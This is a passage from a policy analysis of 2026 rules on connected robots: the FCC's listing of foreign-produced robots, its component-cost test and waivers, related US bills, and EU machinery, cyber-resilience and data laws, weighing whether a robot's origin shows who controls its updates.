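- a sensor that perceives its surroundings
- a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second
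- software that controls its movement, data collection or remote command, including any learned model, whether that runs on the robot or elsewhere

The definition covers humanoids, four-legged robots and wheeled warehouse robots. It also covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers that meet the criteria, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). It excludes fixed industrial arms, road and rail vehicles, underwater vehicles, medical devices and drones, which have their own entry on the list. A humanoid that lifts totes is therefore covered even if it runs the same software as an excluded fixed arm.

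The definition's minimum connection speed suits a rule about surveillance better than one about sabotage. Video needs a fast link, but a stop command may be only 100 bytes, or 800 bits. A connection of 10 kilobits per second could deliver it in 0.08 seconds, and a robot with only that connection would fall outside the definition.

### A threshold based on parts

A covered robot is "foreign-produced" unless it counts as a "domestic end product" under American government purchasing rules. To qualify, it must be made in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65% of total component cost, or more than 75% for robots delivered from 2029. If the tote robot contains $20,000 of components, more than $13,000 of that must be domestic if it is delivered before 2029, and more than $15,000 if it is delivered later.

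This test doesn't depend on who wrote the software. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the definition mentions model weights, yet coverage "turns entirely on hardware provenance". Foreign design doesn't disqualify a robot either. The invented examples below apply the test to new models delivered before 2029.

| Robot | Domestic share of component cost | Who writes and updates the software | Does the listing bar it without a waiver? |
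|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid built in Ohio | 70% | A Chinese company | No |
| Humanoid built in Ohio | 60% | An American company | Yes |
| Humanoid built in Germany | 90% | An American company | Yes |
| Fixed arm built in Japan | 0% | Any company | No |

The first robot could still face restrictions if its supplier is one of the companies that the Covered List names elsewhere, such as Huawei. The FCC has also begun to act against individual parts. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the FCC barred two unnamed devices under rules that took effect in October 2026 because they contained a chip from a Huawei subsidiary.

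Cost is a poor measure of how much control a part gives its maker. A $30 radio module accounts for only 0.15% of the tote robot's component cost, but somebody might be able to use it to stop the robot. A heavy steel frame costs far more and can't receive commands. The test also treats a German motor the same as a Chinese one, because components from allied countries don't count as domestic.

### Waivers and security updates

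A maker of foreign-produced robots has until 1 January 2028 to apply to the Department of War for a conditional approval. According to Steptoe, the application must disclose the origin of the robot's components, design, software and firmware, any foreign government influence on the company, and which organisations are responsible for software updates. This information is useful for working out who controls a robot, but a maker whose robot passes the component test doesn't need a conditional approval, so it doesn't have to disclose any of it under this process.

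Applicants must also submit a plan to expand manufacturing in the United States, with figures for investment, hiring and factory space. On 9 September 2026, the FCC (2026) announced the first approvals for robots, which cover four models from the Swedish company Husqvarna. TechRadar reported in October that Intel had received an exemption for foreign-made factory robots.

The FCC's waiver for robots already authorised lasts until at least 2029 and covers all software updates that keep a device working. It is less clear whether it covers a new learned model that gives an old robot new skills.

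The waiver doesn't cover hardware. Cooley (2026) suggests that makers may be able to petition for permission to change components, as router makers have done, provided that the change doesn't improve the device's performance or alter its functions. That condition could prevent some safety fixes, because a stronger replacement for a weak batch of brakes might count as an improvement.

Cooley also notes that the security determination behind the listing cites dependence on insecure over-the-air updates as one of the dangers. The listing does little about this dependence in robots already authorised, because the waiver lets their makers keep sending updates through the same channels.

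### Rules that do consider who wrote the software

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule covers cars that communicate with the outside world. Unlike the robot listing, its restrictions depend on whether a company has ties to China or Russia. Sidley reports that the rule's software bans start with model year 2027 and its connectivity hardware bans with model year 2030, while the robot listing took effect immediately.

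The car rule covers software for automated driving and for external communication. A car built in Ohio with mostly American parts could therefore break the rule if a Chinese-controlled company wrote its self-driving program. The rule exempts software finished before 17 March 2026, as long as no company with the prohibited ties maintains or changes it afterwards. This exemption comes close to a test of operational independence, because the old code may stay if its author no longer has access to it.

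However, the rule exempts firmware whose main purpose is to control a particular piece of hardware. That exemption could cover a lock hidden in a car's motor controller, like the ones Dragon Sector found in Polish trains.

Two bills in Congress focus on companies instead of factories. The US House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026) covers communications equipment in humanoid and four-legged robots, and software designed to control them, if it comes from a "covered foreign entity". According to PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026*, security agencies would have a year to decide whether the products posed an unacceptable risk. If they missed the deadline, the FCC would have to list all of the products.

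PolicyRisk lists the GUARD Act as in committee, but the House passed part of it in the annual defence bill on 22 July 2026. According to the Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026), the bill would require the Pentagon to begin determining whether Chinese robots should be banned nationwide. Chen reports in the *South China Morning Post* that Section 163 would also stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The House vote alone didn't make either provision law.

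According to Senator Cotton's office, the American Security Robotics Act would ban the federal government from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from foreign entities of concern. ModernAction's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* lists the House version's latest action as its referral to the oversight committee on 2 April 2026. The bill would partly fill a gap in the FCC listing, which doesn't affect federal purchases.

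### Does origin tell you who is in control?

There is a serious security argument for restricting robots by country of origin. A government can order a company under its jurisdiction to misuse an update channel, and a customer abroad may never find out. Since nobody can rule out hidden behaviour in a large learned model, refusing products from a hostile country is a crude but workable precaution that doesn't depend on detecting misuse.

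The FCC (2026) quotes a warning in the determination that attackers could use robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". According to K&L Gates, the determination also cites a flaw, discovered in early 2026, that reportedly gave remote access to as many as 7,000 home robots. Sidley says the flaw exposed camera feeds and maps of people's homes. Like the tunnel in Unitree's robot dog, the flaw shows that remote access is possible, but not that a government planned it.

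When the Commerce Department proposed the connected-vehicle rule in September 2024, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and treating Chinese firms unfairly. The accusation fits the rule's wording, which names China and Russia.

The robot listing is worded differently. Deseret News (2026) reports that the FCC calls it "country neutral", and a humanoid built in Germany or Canada faces the same restriction as one built in China. But Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that China is widely understood to be the target, and the five largest makers of cleaning robots are all Chinese, so a neutrally worded rule can still fall mostly on one country. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the restriction matches a real difference in risk, which the component test measures badly.

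IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* reports that some critics call the listing "market protectionism". The waiver process gives them some support because it considers how many people a company plans to hire in the United States, which has nothing to do with whether an attacker can take over its robots. But the government's determination also names dependence on foreign supply as a separate danger, and more American factories would reduce it. The component test makes much more sense as a way to reduce that dependence than as protection against hidden access.

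A separate objection to favouring domestic products is that their software can still depend on the manufacturer. The trains that locked themselves in Poland came from a Polish manufacturer and belonged to Polish railways, so a rule favouring domestic products would not have prevented the locks. Embodied, whose Moxie robots depended on its servers, was an American company selling mainly to American families.

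A robot's country of origin affects which government can pressure its manufacturer and which courts a customer can turn to. A buyer mainly worried about foreign sabotage may reasonably care about this, but it doesn't protect the buyer from the manufacturer's own decisions.

### What makers may do after the sale

The Machinery Regulation requires protection against "corruption", meaning accidental or deliberate changes to a machine's software or data. Connecting another device, even remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify and protect the software and data that are critical for safety. The machine must be able to show at any time, in an easily accessible form, which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of interventions in that software, legitimate or not.

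The regulation also requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale. The log must cover five years after each upload. For software-based safety systems in autonomous or self-evolving machines, data about safety-related decisions must remain available for one year.

These records would have helped the investigators of the Unitree robots and the Polish trains. But the regulation provides for the logs only so that makers can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It doesn't give the operator a general right to read them. The displayed software version is also weaker evidence than remote attestation. An operator that wants attestation or access to the logs has to put that in the purchase contract.

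The regulation requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by "third parties", which doesn't include the maker. If the maker sends an update signed with its own key, the robot has to record the change but doesn't have to refuse it. A hidden command that stopped the robot in a safe position might not break the safety requirements, because a robot stopped that way creates no hazard. The operator might have a claim for breach of contract, but the safety law may not help.

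Under the regulation, anyone who changes the software takes on a manufacturer's legal duties for the affected parts if the change is a "substantial modification". The term covers physical or digital changes that the original maker didn't plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require significant new protective measures. If the warehouse replaces the learned model with another company's, and the new model moves the arms so fast that the existing stopping function has to be redesigned, the warehouse would probably become the manufacturer of the modified robot. It probably wouldn't if the new model only changes the order in which the robot collects totes.

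The body maker can plan its own updates in advance, so they may never count as substantial modifications, however large they are. It must still keep the robots it sells in conformity. But the rule on substantial modifications gives operators a reason to leave the software with the body maker, even where an open interface would let them replace it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products with a network connection, has more detailed rules on updates. From 11 December 2027, makers have to provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default, but users must be able to opt out or postpone them easily. Makers also have to separate security updates from new features where this is technically feasible. A warehouse could then accept a patch for a Bluetooth flaw without accepting a new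 learned model.

That is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring the operator's consent, but it falls well short of operational independence. The choice concerns security updates and doesn't prevent a maker from tying the robot to its own servers.

Operators have a stronger position on data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products a right to the data their use generates. A maker needs a contract with the user before it can use such data for its own purposes, at least when the data isn't personal. The right extends to people who rent a product, which matters for warehouses that get their robots as a service. A maker could still put broad permission in the contract's small print, so the operator has to read it before the robot arrives.
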